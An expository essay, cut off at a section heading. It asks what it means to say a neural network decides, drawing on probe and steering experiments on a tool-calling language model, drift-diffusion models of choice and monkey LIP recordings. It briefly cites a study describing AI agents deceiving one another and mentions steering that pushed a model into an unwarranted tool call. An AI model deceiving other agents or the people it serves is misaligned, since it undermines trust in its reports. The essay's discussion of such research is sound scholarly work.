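# Attributing decisions and estimates to the internal computations of neural networks

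## What is being asked when a network is said to decide

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples, through small adjustments to a very large number of numerical settings. Nobody writes out the calculations that a trained network performs, and researchers who study them often describe them in psychological words, saying that a network "decides" to use a software tool, holds an "estimate" of some quantity, or "commits" to an answer. Some of these words come from everyday talk about people, and others from psychology and neuroscience, where mathematical models treat a choice as the result of evidence building up. Philosophers and scientists disagree about what such words mean when applied to a network and what evidence would show that they are true of one.

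*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) contains a small example that shows where the difficulty lies. Qwen3-4B, a small language model whose weights anyone can download, received the request "play baby Shark". Its only tool was set_volume, a function that changes the audio playback volume. Before the model wrote anything, a statistical predictor trained on other requests gave a probability of 0.16 that it would call the tool. As predicted, the model did not call it. It wrote several sentences of reasoning, noted that changing the volume does not play a song, and told the user that it could not play it. In another run, the researchers added a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activity while it worked. After some rambling reasoning, the model concluded that the volume should be set to 100 and called the tool.

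Whether the model had decided against the tool before it started to reason in the undisturbed run depends on what counts as deciding. It may be enough that an observer could predict the outcome, but an observer can also predict rain from a dark sky, and the sky has decided nothing. Deciding may instead require that the early activity cause the outcome, that nothing the model goes on to write could change it, or that something in the model weighed calling the tool against declining. Some of these conditions can hold without the others, and a reading of 0.16 does not show which of them held.

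### What happens inside a language model

An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function: a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). The result, a, is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes training as changing the weights little by little to reduce a measure of error. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations vary from one input to another. Researchers usually treat the activations at one place in the network as a vector, a list of numbers that they can picture as a point in a space of many dimensions.

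A recurrent network takes its input one step at a time. Its activations at step t, called its state h(t), depend on the new input x(t) and on the state one step earlier: h(t) = f(W·h(t−1) + U·x(t)), where W and U are tables of weights. Because each state depends on the previous one, the state is an obvious place to keep a running total.

The transformer, the design behind most current language models, takes in a whole stretch of text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. It revises these vectors layer by layer, and an operation called attention lets the vector at one position draw on those at earlier positions. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. A forward pass has no loops, so the number of layers limits how many calculations it can do in sequence.

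The network uses the last vector to compute a score z(i) for every token i in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities, p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)). A separate procedure, the sampler, picks one token, either by always taking the most probable one (greedy decoding) or by drawing at random according to the probabilities. The program adds the chosen token to the text, and the next forward pass begins.

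Suppose a network assigns a probability of 0.7 to a token that opens a tool call and 0.3 to a token that opens a plain reply. With greedy decoding, the tool call follows every time. With random sampling, about three runs in ten begin a plain reply instead, although the network's computation up to that point was identical in all of them. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) traces how a difference of one token can grow into a different tool call and then a different course of action. The paper adds that the randomness comes from a pseudo-random number generator, so if engineers hold the generator's state constant, along with the weights, the text and the numerical details of the hardware and software, the same token comes out again.

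Many recent models also write an intermediate text, known as a chain of thought and here called reasoning text, before their answer. Each token of it becomes input to later forward passes, so a model can work through problems that need more successive steps than one pass can hold. In the song case, the model appeared to discover in its reasoning text that it could not play music, so it is striking that a forecast made before the first word of that text was correct.

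### Reading the activity and changing it

The 0.16 comes from a probe, a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read some piece of information from a network's activations. Esakkiraja and colleagues ran the model on many requests and recorded the activation vector x at a chosen layer and position. They labelled each vector by whether the model called a tool and fitted a logistic regression, ŷ = σ(w·x), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weights w define a direction in activation space, and the further x lies along that direction, the closer ŷ is to 1. The researchers counted a ŷ of 0.5 or more as a prediction that the model would call a tool. They trained separate probes for different layers and for different moments, from just before the reasoning text to just after it.

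A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it, because, as Millière and Buckner stress, a network may carry information that plays no role in producing its output. The probe's weights w and the cut at 0.5 are also part of the researchers' code, not part of the model.

Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention, and steering is a common one. To build a steering vector, Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the activations from requests where the model called a tool and subtracted the average from requests where it did not: v = μ₊ − μ₋. They then added a multiple of v to the activations during a new run, h′ = h + αv, with α = 12 in the song case. If behaviour changes, then pushing the activations in that direction affects what the model does. However, a large push may move the activations somewhere they never go unaided,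 so the change is weaker evidence about the ordinary run than it first appears. Removing information is a useful complement to adding it. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which researchers erased the difference between singular and plural from a model's activations and found that the model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects, as one would expect if it had been relying on that information.

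### Behaviour, mechanism and the word

Three questions tend to run together when someone says that a network decides.

One question is whether a network behaves as psychologists' mathematical models of decision-making predict. In the best known of these, the drift-diffusion model, noisy evidence adds up until the total reaches a set level and triggers a choice. Models of this kind predict which option is chosen and how long the choice takes. Researchers can compare a network's outputs with these predictions without looking inside the network.

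The question about mechanism is whether some part of the network does what the model describes. That would mean that a quantity inside the network grows as evidence comes in and brings on the choice when it reaches a certain level. A good fit to behaviour does not settle this, because many different procedures can produce the same outputs. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, borrow the philosophy of science's distinction between a descriptive model, which captures a regularity, and a mechanistic one, which captures the parts and causes that produce it. The way a system breaks down, or errs in unusual cases, can still favour one account of its insides over another, and they do not conclude that behaviour is poor evidence about mechanism.

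Even if we accept the claims about the network's behaviour and mechanism, we can also ask whether it follows that "decides" is true, and if so, what it is true of.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), another recent tool-calling paper, shows how quickly the questions merge. Its method compares a probe's reading p with a threshold τ, and the paper calls the result a "binary decision". If p is below τ, the software starts the model's response with a ready-made sentence saying that no tool is needed. If p is above τ, the sentence says that one is. The model continues from there. This is sensible engineering, but the engineers wrote the comparison and can move τ to trade accuracy against cost. In a model of accumulating evidence, the threshold is supposed to belong to whatever is deciding. Here it is outside the network, so a reader who wants to know what "already" happened inside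 must look at something other than the "binary decision".

### The person and the part

We can attribute judging to a whole person, as when someone judges a competition, or to part of a person, as when a neuroscientist says that the early visual system judges depth from the difference between the two eyes' images. Drayson, in *Personal/subpersonal distinction*, calls these personal-level and subpersonal-level attributions and traces the distinction to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who introduced it in 1969. Cognitive science relies heavily on subpersonal attributions to explain a person's capacities. It explains mental arithmetic, for example, by dividing it among components with narrower capacities, such as one that rehearses sounds and another that handles visual material.

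Some philosophers think this way of talking is fundamentally mistaken. In *Seven misconceptions about the mereological fallacy*, Smit and Hacker define the error as ascribing to parts of an animal psychological predicates that apply only to the behaving animal as a whole. They concede that this is not strictly a fallacy, because misdescribing a brain is not itself an argument, though it leads to bad ones. The objection does not cover every psychological word, since people readily accept that a leg can hurt. Dennett replies, in a passage Drayson quotes, that parts of the brain do things "strikingly like guessing, deciding, believing, jumping to conclusions", and that this likeness justifies extending the words to them.

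Both sides of that quarrel agree that the whole is the animal. With a language model, what counts as the whole is in dispute, starting with whether it includes the sampler. In a discussion of copyright, *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) maintains that a language model outputs a probability distribution, not the next token. *Heads or Tails* (2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution together with a sampling function. The definition affects whether the earlier network, with odds of 0.7 and 0.3, can be said to pick a course. If the sampler lies outside the model, the model never picks one. If the sampler lies inside, the model does pick, but the last step is a draw from a random number generator. Picking tokens does not complete the act either, because a tool call is only text until a surrounding program recognises it as a call and runs it.

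Murray Shanahan, in *Talking about Large Language Models* (2024), stresses the difference between the bare model and the system around it. He considers it a category mistake to credit the bare model with beliefs about the world, since it only models which words are likely to follow which. He thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs, though a simple question-answering program still does not. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, proposes that a user's partner in conversation is a virtual entity that belongs to one thread of conversation and its memory, rather than the abstract model or the hardware running it. Another candidate for the holder of beliefs is the *character*, a person-like thing that a model simulates. Keeling and Street (2026) ask whether characters have beliefs, desires and intentions, and report Jonathan Birch's view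 that they do not, because a character is a projection in the user's mind and several models may help simulate it within one conversation.

"It decided not to call the tool" might be about a direction in the activations of one layer, the network, the network with its sampler and surrounding program, or a character in a conversation. Evidence for one of these claims need not support the others. A probe's results, for example, are directly about the activations it reads.

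### What a reader will expect

The choice of word matters because "decision" comes with expectations. A person who has decided has normally weighed alternatives, committed to the result, and become its author, someone who can be asked why. Keshet (2026) bases his case against language models on these expectations in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*. He argues that a model may give different answers on different runs, but only because it draws on a learned distribution, and "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". He compares a person who deliberately deceives someone with a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Both cause something, but only the deceiver does something that expresses a commitment. Keshet is concerned with the conditions of moral responsibility, which are stricter than what most researchers mean when they write that a network decided something. Even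 so, his paper fairly describes what an ordinary reader may take the word to imply.

Calling something an estimate implies that it can be wrong. Keshet gives the example of a thermometer that shows 22°C in a colder room. He says it is malfunctioning, not mistaken, because its reading means something only to the people who use it. Millière and Buckner agree that a genuine representation must be capable of error, but they allow a learning process to supply the standard. On their view, an internal state can be wrong if training selected it to track one thing and something else activates it. Applying this standard requires separating the model's errors from the probe's. In the song case, if the model had called the tool after a reading of 0.16, the probe's reading would certainly have been wrong, but we could not yet conclude anything about an estimate of the model's own.

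Specialists can have these expectations too. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks, reports that Ibrahim and Cheng found human-like phrasing increasing in computer-science abstracts. It also reports that Kambhampati and colleagues prefer the term "intermediate computations" to "reasoning", which they argue has led even experts to overestimate what the systems can do. *NLP Meets the World* (2025) points to a gap between the professions and the public. A person who hallucinates is presumably thinking, even if badly, but researchers who say that a language model hallucinates do not agree on whether it thinks at all. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) asks researchers to be cautious when a word implies something the experiment did not test. For example, calling an output deceptive implies that the system kept an accurate version of the facts while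 giving a false one.

There is a reasonable case for using the words anyway. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how AI agents trade honesty against other aims, describes its agents as trusting and deceiving one another. It defends this language because an observer who attributes a goal to an agent after watching half of a run can forecast the other half far better than one who does not. The paper makes no claim about the mental states these words would denote in a human. Shanahan also does not object to saying that a watch "does not realize" the clocks have changed, since nobody who says this treats the watch as able to try harder.

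The defence covers forecasting, which the probe did well in the song case. But readers who are told that a model had decided before it began to reason will also conclude that the reasoning came too late to matter, and someone who relies on the written reasoning to find out why a system acted as it did may stop reading it. Whether they should stop depends on what happened inside the model, which a successful forecast does not establish.

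## How an accumulation-to-threshold model works

The drift-diffusion model and its relatives are called accumulation-to-threshold models. Psychologists took the idea behind them from statistics, where statisticians use it to decide how much data to collect before drawing a conclusion.

### Wald's test

Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* traces the sequential probability ratio test to Columbia University during the Second World War. Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis, analysts there for the US government's Statistical Research Group, ran into a problem that led the statistician Abraham Wald to devise the test. The person running it checks the evidence after every observation and stops as soon as it is strong enough, instead of fixing the amount of data in advance. Wald published the theory in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), as the war was ending.

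Suppose someone has picked up one of two coins and has no idea which. The first lands heads with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. A head is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely with the first coin, so each head multiplies the odds that it is the first coin by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each head adds ln 1.5, about 0.405, to a running total called the log-likelihood ratio, and each tail subtracts the same amount. After heads, heads, tails, heads, the total is 0.81. The total depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails, so 108 heads and 100 tails give the same total as 8 heads and no tails.

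To be right 95% of the time, the person needs odds of 19 to 1, so the total must reach ln 19, about 2.94, in either direction. A lead of seven gives only 2.84, so the person stops tossing when heads or tails is eight ahead, which gives 3.24. The odds are then about 26 to 1 and the error rate is 3.8%, a little better than the 5% target because the total moves in steps and overshoots the threshold.

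With the heads-heavy coin, the test takes about 37 tosses on average. The lead grows by an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per toss. When the tossing stops, the lead is +8 in 96.2% of cases and −8 in the rest, an average of 7.4, and 7.4/0.2 = 37. Someone who fixed the number of tosses beforehand and went with the majority would need nearly 80 to be as accurate. The sequential test needs fewer because it stops early when the results are lopsided. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

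### The drift-diffusion model

Now let the observations come faster and carry less weight each, until the total is changing at every instant. As Bogacz, Brown and colleagues explain in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, Wald's test then turns into the drift-diffusion model:

dx = v dt + s dW

The decision variable x is the running total. Over a short time dt, it changes by a steady amount, v dt, plus a random amount, s dW, with mean zero and variance s² dt. The drift rate v is the average change per unit of time, and the noise s sets the size of the fluctuations. The starting point is the value of x at time zero, usually 0. Accumulation stops when x first reaches either of two thresholds, +A or −A, and the one it reaches determines the choice. Psychologists model the measured response time as the decision time plus a non-decision time, which covers everything else, such as taking in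 the stimulus and pressing a key.

If v is positive, +A is the correct choice. For a process that starts at 0, the two main results are:

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2vA/s²))

mean decision time = (A/v) · tanh(vA/s²)

Both formulas follow the same logic as the coin calculation. The quantity 2vA/s² is the log-likelihood ratio when x reaches +A, as 8 × ln 1.5 was for the coins. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, and A · tanh(vA/s²) is the average value of x when a run stops, which is less than A because some runs end at −A. Dividing this average by the average speed, v, gives the average time to stop.

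With v = s = 1 and A = 1, the model makes errors on about 12% of trials and takes 0.76 units of time on average. Raising A to 2 reduces errors to about 1.8% but increases the average time to 1.93. This is the speed-accuracy trade-off. A higher threshold gives the noise more time to average out, but it makes the choice slower. Lowering the drift rate to v = 0.5 while keeping A = 1 increases both errors, to 27%, and average time, to 0.92. So if one person is slow and accurate and another is slow and inaccurate, a high threshold accounts for the first person's slowness in the model, and a low drift rate accounts for the second's.

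An experimenter can also fix the time at which the answer must be given. In the simplest model, the answer is then the sign of x at that time, and the threshold is not used. With v = s = 1 and the time fixed at 0.76, the error rate is 19%, compared with 12% for the threshold rule with the same average time. The threshold rule does better because it spends less time on trials where the evidence happens to be clear and more on trials where it is not.

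The starting point strongly affects the error rate. Errors drop from 12% to 3% if x starts halfway to the correct threshold, at 0.5 with A = 1, and rise to 36% if it starts halfway to the wrong one. Because future changes in x don't depend on how it reached its present value, the error rate is also 3% when x began at 0 and has climbed to 0.5. An observer who could see x at that moment would predict the choice correctly 97% of the time, although further evidence could still reverse the outcome. A signal can therefore predict the choice very accurately before there is any commitment.

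The best threshold depends on the goal. Suppose the goal is to score as many points per unit of time as possible, with one point for each correct answer and a wait of 1 time unit between trials. With v = s = 1, a threshold of 1 gives 0.50 points per unit of time, while a threshold of 2 gives only 0.34. If the wait is 20 units, the higher threshold gives a slightly better rate, because a slower choice adds relatively little to the total time and each error wastes a long trial. Bogacz and colleagues tested the idea on twenty adults who judged whether dots were moving left or right and earned a cent for each correct answer. For one typical participant, the fitted threshold rose from 0.16 to 0.22 as the delay between trials grew from half a second to two seconds. However, the researchers let only the threshold differ between these conditions, so the fit shows that a change in threshold is enough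 to describe the data but doesn't rule out other changes.

### Ratcliff's model of human response times

Psychologists took the model seriously because it could explain the shape of the distribution of response times, not because of average times. A person who makes the same kind of quick choice hundreds of times will usually answer in well under a second but occasionally take much longer, so the distribution has a long right tail. Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978 that a diffusion process could account for such data in tests of memory. *Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff, Smith and colleagues, 2016) reviews later work and describes the shape of the distribution as one of the strongest tests of the model.

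The tail arises because evenly spaced speeds produce unevenly spaced arrival times. Three runs that cover a distance of 1 at average speeds of 1.5, 1 and 0.5 take times of 0.67, 1 and 2. To fit the model, researchers search for the parameter values that best reproduce both the proportion of errors and the full spread of response times. The full spread matters because a model can fit the middle of it and miss the extremes. In one letter-recognition task that Ratcliff and colleagues discuss, a version of the model matched the median response time well but missed the fastest and slowest responses by several hundred milliseconds.

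The basic model also wrongly predicts that errors take exactly as long as correct responses when the starting point is midway between the thresholds. Ratcliff addressed this by letting the drift rate vary from trial to trial. Suppose half the trials have a drift rate of 2 and half a drift rate of 0.5, with s = A = 1. Most errors come from the trials with the lower drift rate, because those trials are both slower and more error-prone. Errors then take 0.90 units on average and correct responses 0.67, even though the two take equally long within each kind of trial. People in a hurry show the opposite pattern, with errors faster than correct responses. Later versions explain this by letting the starting point vary, since a run that begins near the wrong threshold can reach it quickly.

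Without these additions, the model is incompatible with data from either humans or rats, according to *Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference Between Human and Rat*. *A method, framework, and tutorial for efficiently simulating models of decision-making* describes the full version, which has seven parameters: the drift rate, the threshold, the starting point, the non-decision time, and three that measure how much the drift rate, starting point and non-decision time vary between trials.

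The model's complexity lets researchers distinguish between explanations that look the same in raw averages. For example, older adults respond more slowly than younger ones. Ratcliff and colleagues report that in many tasks, older adults' fitted thresholds are further apart and their non-decision time is longer, but their drift rate is no lower. This suggests that they are mostly being more careful, rather than taking in information less well. Researchers have since applied the model to sleep deprivation, alcohol, dyslexia, bees and slime moulds.

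### Leaks, races and falling thresholds

The drift-diffusion model keeps a single total, in which evidence for one option is automatically evidence against the other. Many psychologists find it more natural, and more like a brain, to give each option its own total. In the leaky competing accumulator model of Marius Usher and James McClelland, the two totals y₁ and y₂ receive inputs I₁ and I₂, drain away at a rate k, and inhibit each other with strength w:

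dy₁ = (I₁ − k·y₁ − w·y₂) dt + noise

dy₂ = (I₂ − k·y₂ − w·y₁) dt + noise

This looks like quite a different mechanism. But subtract one line from the other, and the difference between the totals obeys

d(y₁ − y₂) = [(I₁ − I₂) + (w − k)(y₁ − y₂)] dt + noise

If leak and inhibition are equal, the (w − k) term disappears, leaving the drift-diffusion equation. Bogacz and colleagues show that when both are also strong relative to the noise, the whole model behaves almost exactly like a drift-diffusion model. If leak is stronger than inhibition, early evidence fades and late evidence counts for more. If inhibition is stronger, an early lead tends to grow, so early evidence counts for more. These imbalances show up in the integration weights, which measure how much the evidence at each position in a sequence influences the final choice. Experiments in which people judge a series of items have found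 both patterns.

In a race model, each option has a total that rises independently of the others, and the first to reach its threshold wins. Bogacz and colleagues prove that this kind of model does not reduce to the drift-diffusion model and is not optimal in Wald's sense. Race models are still useful, particularly when one of the processes produces no observable response. Heathcote and Matzke (2022) describe experiments in which people must sometimes cancel a response they have begun to prepare. A successful cancellation leaves no response to time. If the data come from a race between a "go" process and a "stop" process, though, researchers can estimate how fast the stop process was from the responses it failed to prevent. That estimate is reliable only if the race assumption is correct.

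In a third group of models, the thresholds move closer together over time, so less and less evidence is needed. This makes sense when easy and hard trials are mixed, because a fixed threshold does not correspond to a fixed degree of certainty. In the earlier example, the chance of error on reaching a threshold of 1 was 12% with a drift rate of 1 and 27% with a drift rate of 0.5. A total that is still near zero after a long time suggests a hard trial, on which more waiting will help little. Falling thresholds also make errors slower than correct responses, even when the drift rate does not vary. Ratcliff and colleagues are unconvinced that people use falling thresholds. They cite an analysis of ten studies from three laboratories in which fixed thresholds better described the great majority of participants, and most of the support for falling thresholds came from monkeys or from people doing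 tasks designed for monkeys.

### Which symbols carry psychological names

Nearly everything in the model has two descriptions, one of which is pure arithmetic.

| Part of the model | What it does | Usual psychological reading |
|---|---|---|
| x | running total | balance of evidence |
| drift rate, v | average change in x per unit of time | quality of the evidence, or ease of the task |
| noise, s | size of the random fluctuations | unreliability of the evidence |
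| starting point | value of x at time zero | bias or expectation |
| threshold, A | level at which the process stops | caution |
| first crossing | which level x reaches, and when | decision |
| non-decision time | amount added to the crossing time | perceiving and moving |

The equations work just as well without the right-hand column. Suppose a gambler and an opponent start with 8 dollars each and bet a dollar a round, and the gambler wins each round with probability 0.6. The gambler goes broke 3.8% of the time, and the game lasts 37 rounds on average. These figures match the coin test because the gambler's money rises and falls exactly as the coin-tosser's lead does. The game ends when the money first reaches one of two thresholds, 0 or 16 dollars, but the money is not evidence about anything, and no one would call its reaching 16 dollars a decision.

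The equations alone don't justify calling the drift rate "quality of evidence" or the threshold "caution", so psychologists usually look for support in experiments that change one thing at a time. If making the stimulus harder to see lowers only the drift rate, and asking people to be accurate raises only the threshold, then the names seem reasonable. Smith and Ratcliff, in *Psychology and neurobiology of simple decisions*, describe an experiment in which people judged distances between dots. A model with exactly these restrictions fits the results well, apart from some misses in the range of accuracy and in the slowest responses.

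*The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* (Dutilh, Annis and colleagues, 2018) was a harder test of whether the model's parameters measure what their names suggest. Twenty students judged the direction of moving dots while the researchers varied the difficulty, the instruction to be fast or accurate, and how often each direction came up. Seventeen teams of experts then received 14 pairs of conditions and had to infer from the responses alone whether ease, caution, bias or non-decision time had changed. They were right 71% of the time on average. Teams that used diffusion models scored about 73 or 74%, as did two teams that fitted no model and instead used rules of thumb drawn from long experience with the models.

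The teams' mistakes differed depending on the model they used. When the students were told to be accurate, teams using diffusion models tended to conclude that non-decision time had gone up as well as caution. Teams using a race model, the linear ballistic accumulator, often concluded that the task had become easier. Either could be true, because someone trying to be accurate might check the button before pressing it or might concentrate harder. When the researchers rescored the answers assuming that the instruction does lengthen non-decision time, the simple diffusion model's average rose from 74% to 83% and the race model's fell from 66% to 56%. Testing whether a parameter measures caution therefore requires knowing what an instruction changes inside a person, which is what the parameter was supposed to reveal.

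Sometimes the model changes the psychological explanation of a result. In a go/no-go task, people respond to one kind of stimulus and hold back for another, and clinical researchers commonly use the results to measure the ability to suppress a response. Ratcliff and colleagues point out that a diffusion model with an unseen threshold for "no-go" explains the same results as a bias toward responding, represented by a starting point closer to "go".

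### What a good fit establishes

A good fit counts in the model's favor because the model would fail if response times did not have a long right tail. Several rival models have failed. Smith and Ratcliff report that most models with separate totals either predict the wrong shape for the response-time distribution or cannot produce fast errors. When the model does fit, a few parameters describe how choices and response times are related across many conditions, and researchers can use those parameters to compare people and tasks.

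Estimating the parameters has also become very easy. In *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling*, Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) trained a single neural network to estimate parameters for more than 14.6 billion configurations of diffusion and race models. Training took about a day on one graphics processor. They warn of a "theory gap" between estimating a model's parameters and showing that its assumptions are adequate. When they applied their method to human data, the fits broadly reproduced the distributions of response times but had systematic errors, mainly among the slower responses.

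Multiplying the drift rate v, the noise s and the threshold A by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged, because vA/s² and A/v stay the same. Researchers therefore cannot determine the scale from response times and choices, and have to set one parameter by convention, usually the noise, often at 0.1. This convention can mislead them when they compare people. Suppose the model accurately describes two people who have the same drift rate and threshold, but one has half as much noise. If a researcher assumes that the noise is equal, the fit will give that person twice the drift rate and twice the threshold of the other. The researcher will then wrongly conclude that this person gets better evidence and is more cautious, when the two differ only in noise.

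Another limit is that different mechanisms can produce nearly the same data. Smith and Ratcliff found that the leaky competing accumulator fitted their dot experiment about as well as the diffusion model did, although the accumulator model has two totals and the diffusion model has only one. Ratcliff and colleagues describe a simulation in which the drift rate rose gradually over 50 milliseconds instead of starting at full strength. The standard model fitted the simulated responses almost perfectly by adjusting its other parameters, so a researcher could not have told from the fit alone that the process was different.

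In *Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time*, Jones and Dzhafarov (2014) argued that the model can reproduce any set of responses and response times if modellers may choose any distribution for the variation between trials. This is easiest to see when there is no noise within a trial. If x moves in a straight line, a response after half a second requires a speed of A/0.5, and a response after one second requires a speed of A/1. Modellers who are free to choose the speeds can therefore match every response time, using negative speeds for responses at the lower threshold.

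Ratcliff and colleagues reply that this is a different model from theirs. Accounting for errors this way requires an odd two-peaked distribution of speeds, and a new one for every condition of the experiment. Within-trial noise also prevents the standard model from fitting every possible pattern of data. *The falsifiability of actual decision-making models* (2014) adds that nobody in half a century had proposed the infinitely flexible version. These are good replies to the charge that the models are unfalsifiable. They are less helpful for inferring a mechanism from response times, because ruling out the alternatives depends partly on the modeller's own assumption about the shape of the variation between trials.

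The linear ballistic accumulator, a model in regular use, gives each option a total that starts at a random level and rises in a straight line, at a speed that varies from trial to trial, with no noise along the way. The starting levels and speeds therefore determine the winner at the outset, whereas in a drift-diffusion model the outcome stays open until x reaches a threshold. Dutilh and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two models led to the same conclusion about how ageing affects memory decisions. A researcher could fit either model to a person's responses and speak of evidence, caution and a decision without learning whether the choice was still open halfway through the trial. Finding that out requires measurements taken during the trial, such as recordings from neurons.

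## What recordings from brains show about accumulation and commitment

Many of the recordings that bear on these models come from monkeys watching moving dots. The monkey keeps its eyes on a central point while dots flicker in a small patch of the screen. Some of the dots shift together to the left or right, and the others reappear at random places. The monkey reports the direction by moving its eyes to a target on the left or right, and correct answers earn a drink. Coherence is the probability that a dot moves in the shared direction, and experimenters vary it to change the task's difficulty. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, used coherences from 51.2%, which is easy, to 0%, where the computer picks the "correct" side at random.

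Any brief stretch of the display is an unreliable guide to the direction, so watching for longer helps. In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* (Stine, Trautmann and colleagues, 2023), two monkeys could answer whenever they liked. They made no errors at 51.2% coherence and were close to guessing on the weakest motion, and their average response times ranged from under half a second to more than a second. The researchers also added 100-millisecond pulses of weak motion at random moments. Early pulses still affected choices made nearly a second later, which is hard to explain unless the monkeys were adding up evidence over time.

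### Ramps in area LIP

The lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is part of the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain. Many of its neurons fire when a monkey is planning to look at a particular place, called the neuron's response field. In a typical experiment, one of the two targets is in the response field of the neuron being studied.

Averaged over many trials, the neuron's firing rate climbs before the monkey chooses that target and falls before it chooses the other one. The climb is steeper when the coherence is higher. *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making*, a 2012 review, cites Shadlen and Newsome for this finding and remarks that the firing rate looked like a direct neural version of the accumulating evidence. The rate reaches the same level just before the eye movement, however hard the trial was. Zylberberg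 and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, consider this consistent with a threshold. So the slope of the ramp behaves like the drift rate, and its end point like the level at which accumulation stops.

The averages also fit some versions of the model better than others. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* (Steinemann, Stine and colleagues, 2024), activity did not converge on a common level when the monkey chose the target outside the response field. A race between two totals predicts this, because only the winner has to reach its threshold. Activity also rose somewhat on trials with 0% coherence, when the dots favoured neither side. Steinemann and colleagues attribute this rise to a growing urgency signal, which has the same effect as thresholds that fall over time.

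### Ramps or steps

A rising average across trials does not prove that activity rises gradually on any single trial. Suppose a neuron fires at 20 spikes per second until it jumps to 40, and the jump is equally likely to come at any time between 200 and 600 milliseconds. After 300 milliseconds, a quarter of the trials have jumped, so the average rate is 25. After 400 milliseconds it is 30, and after 500 it is 35. The average rises steadily even though the rate on each trial changes in a single jump.

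Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, looked for such jumps in 40 LIP neurons whose average responses ramped and whose responses depended strongly on the choice. They fitted two models to the spikes from individual trials, without giving either model the monkey's choices. In the ramping model, the firing rate drifts and fluctuates until it reaches an upper bound. In the stepping model, the firing rate starts at one level and jumps once, up or down, at a random time. The slope of the ramp depends on the coherence, as do the timing and direction of the jump.

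The stepping model fit 31 of the 40 neurons (78%) better than the ramping model did. Among neurons for which one model was clearly better, 25 favored stepping and 6 favored ramping. Both models reproduced the average firing rates fairly well, but they differed on how much the rates varied from trial to trial. The stepping model explained 40% of the pattern in this variability, while the ramping model did worse than a constant would have. Latimer and colleagues cautioned that neurons stepping at different times could still add up to a gradual ramp across the population, and that the accumulation might happen elsewhere in the brain, with LIP reflecting the result.

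Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"*, replied that sudden steps in firing rate are incompatible with other experiments. If LIP neurons jumped when the decision was over, then on slow trials they should stay at a neutral level until just before the eye movement, but they do not. If they jumped at scattered times during the decision, each neuron should respond less to later evidence, because it would probably have jumped already. But when monkeys see a series of shapes that each favour one target to some degree, LIP neurons keep adjusting their firing by graded amounts, and later shapes affect them no less than early ones.

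The critics also doubted that the monkey in Latimer's data was accumulating evidence for most of the trial. Its accuracy was the same whether it watched for 500 milliseconds or 1,000, and Shadlen and colleagues estimated that it used between 70 and 310 milliseconds of the motion. A short ramp that begins at a random moment looks much like a step, but the ramping model had to start at a fixed time, while the stepping model could place its jump anywhere. In *Response to Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"* (Latimer, Yates and colleagues, 2016), the original team answered that these points went beyond their claim, which was only that steps gave a better statistical description of most of the recorded neurons.

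Zylberberg and Shadlen then found a more specific problem. The ramping model had an upper bound but no lower one, so when the motion went against a neuron's target, the modelled rate kept sinking towards zero. Real LIP neurons level off at around 10 spikes per second. They simulated neurons that followed a drift-diffusion process and ran Latimer's code on them. With one exception, the code classified the simulated data correctly. They then added a constant 10 spikes per second to every simulated neuron, and the same code strongly favoured the stepping model.

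*Discrete stepping and nonlinear ramping dynamics underlie spiking* (Zoltowski and colleagues, 2019) revised the ramping model and found that it accounted for about as many neurons as the stepping model did. For many neurons, though, the fitted ramps were so noisy that they differed little from steps. Spikes recorded from one neuron at a time therefore seem unable to settle whether neurons ramp or step.

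Recording from many neurons at once gives a clearer view of a single trial. Steinemann and colleagues recorded 54 to 203 LIP neurons at a time in two monkeys and combined their activity into one weighted sum. On single trials the sum wandered up and down, and the sums from different trials spread further apart over time, as expected if noise accumulates. In a drift-diffusion process without thresholds, the correlation between the values at times t₁ and t₂, measured from the start of accumulation, is √(t₁/t₂), which is 0.71 between 100 and 200 milliseconds and 0.82 between 200 and 300. After allowing for smoothing and some unexplained variability, they found correlations close to the predicted ones.

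This is good evidence for gradual accumulation, but the correlations alone don't rule out a sudden step. A sum that jumped once per trial, up or down with equal probability and at a uniformly random time, would give exactly the same formula for the correlations. The better evidence against steps is that the recorded traces meander instead of staying at one level and then moving to another. Even so, the finding applies to the sum, and the individual neurons in it may behave differently from one another.

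### Silencing the neurons

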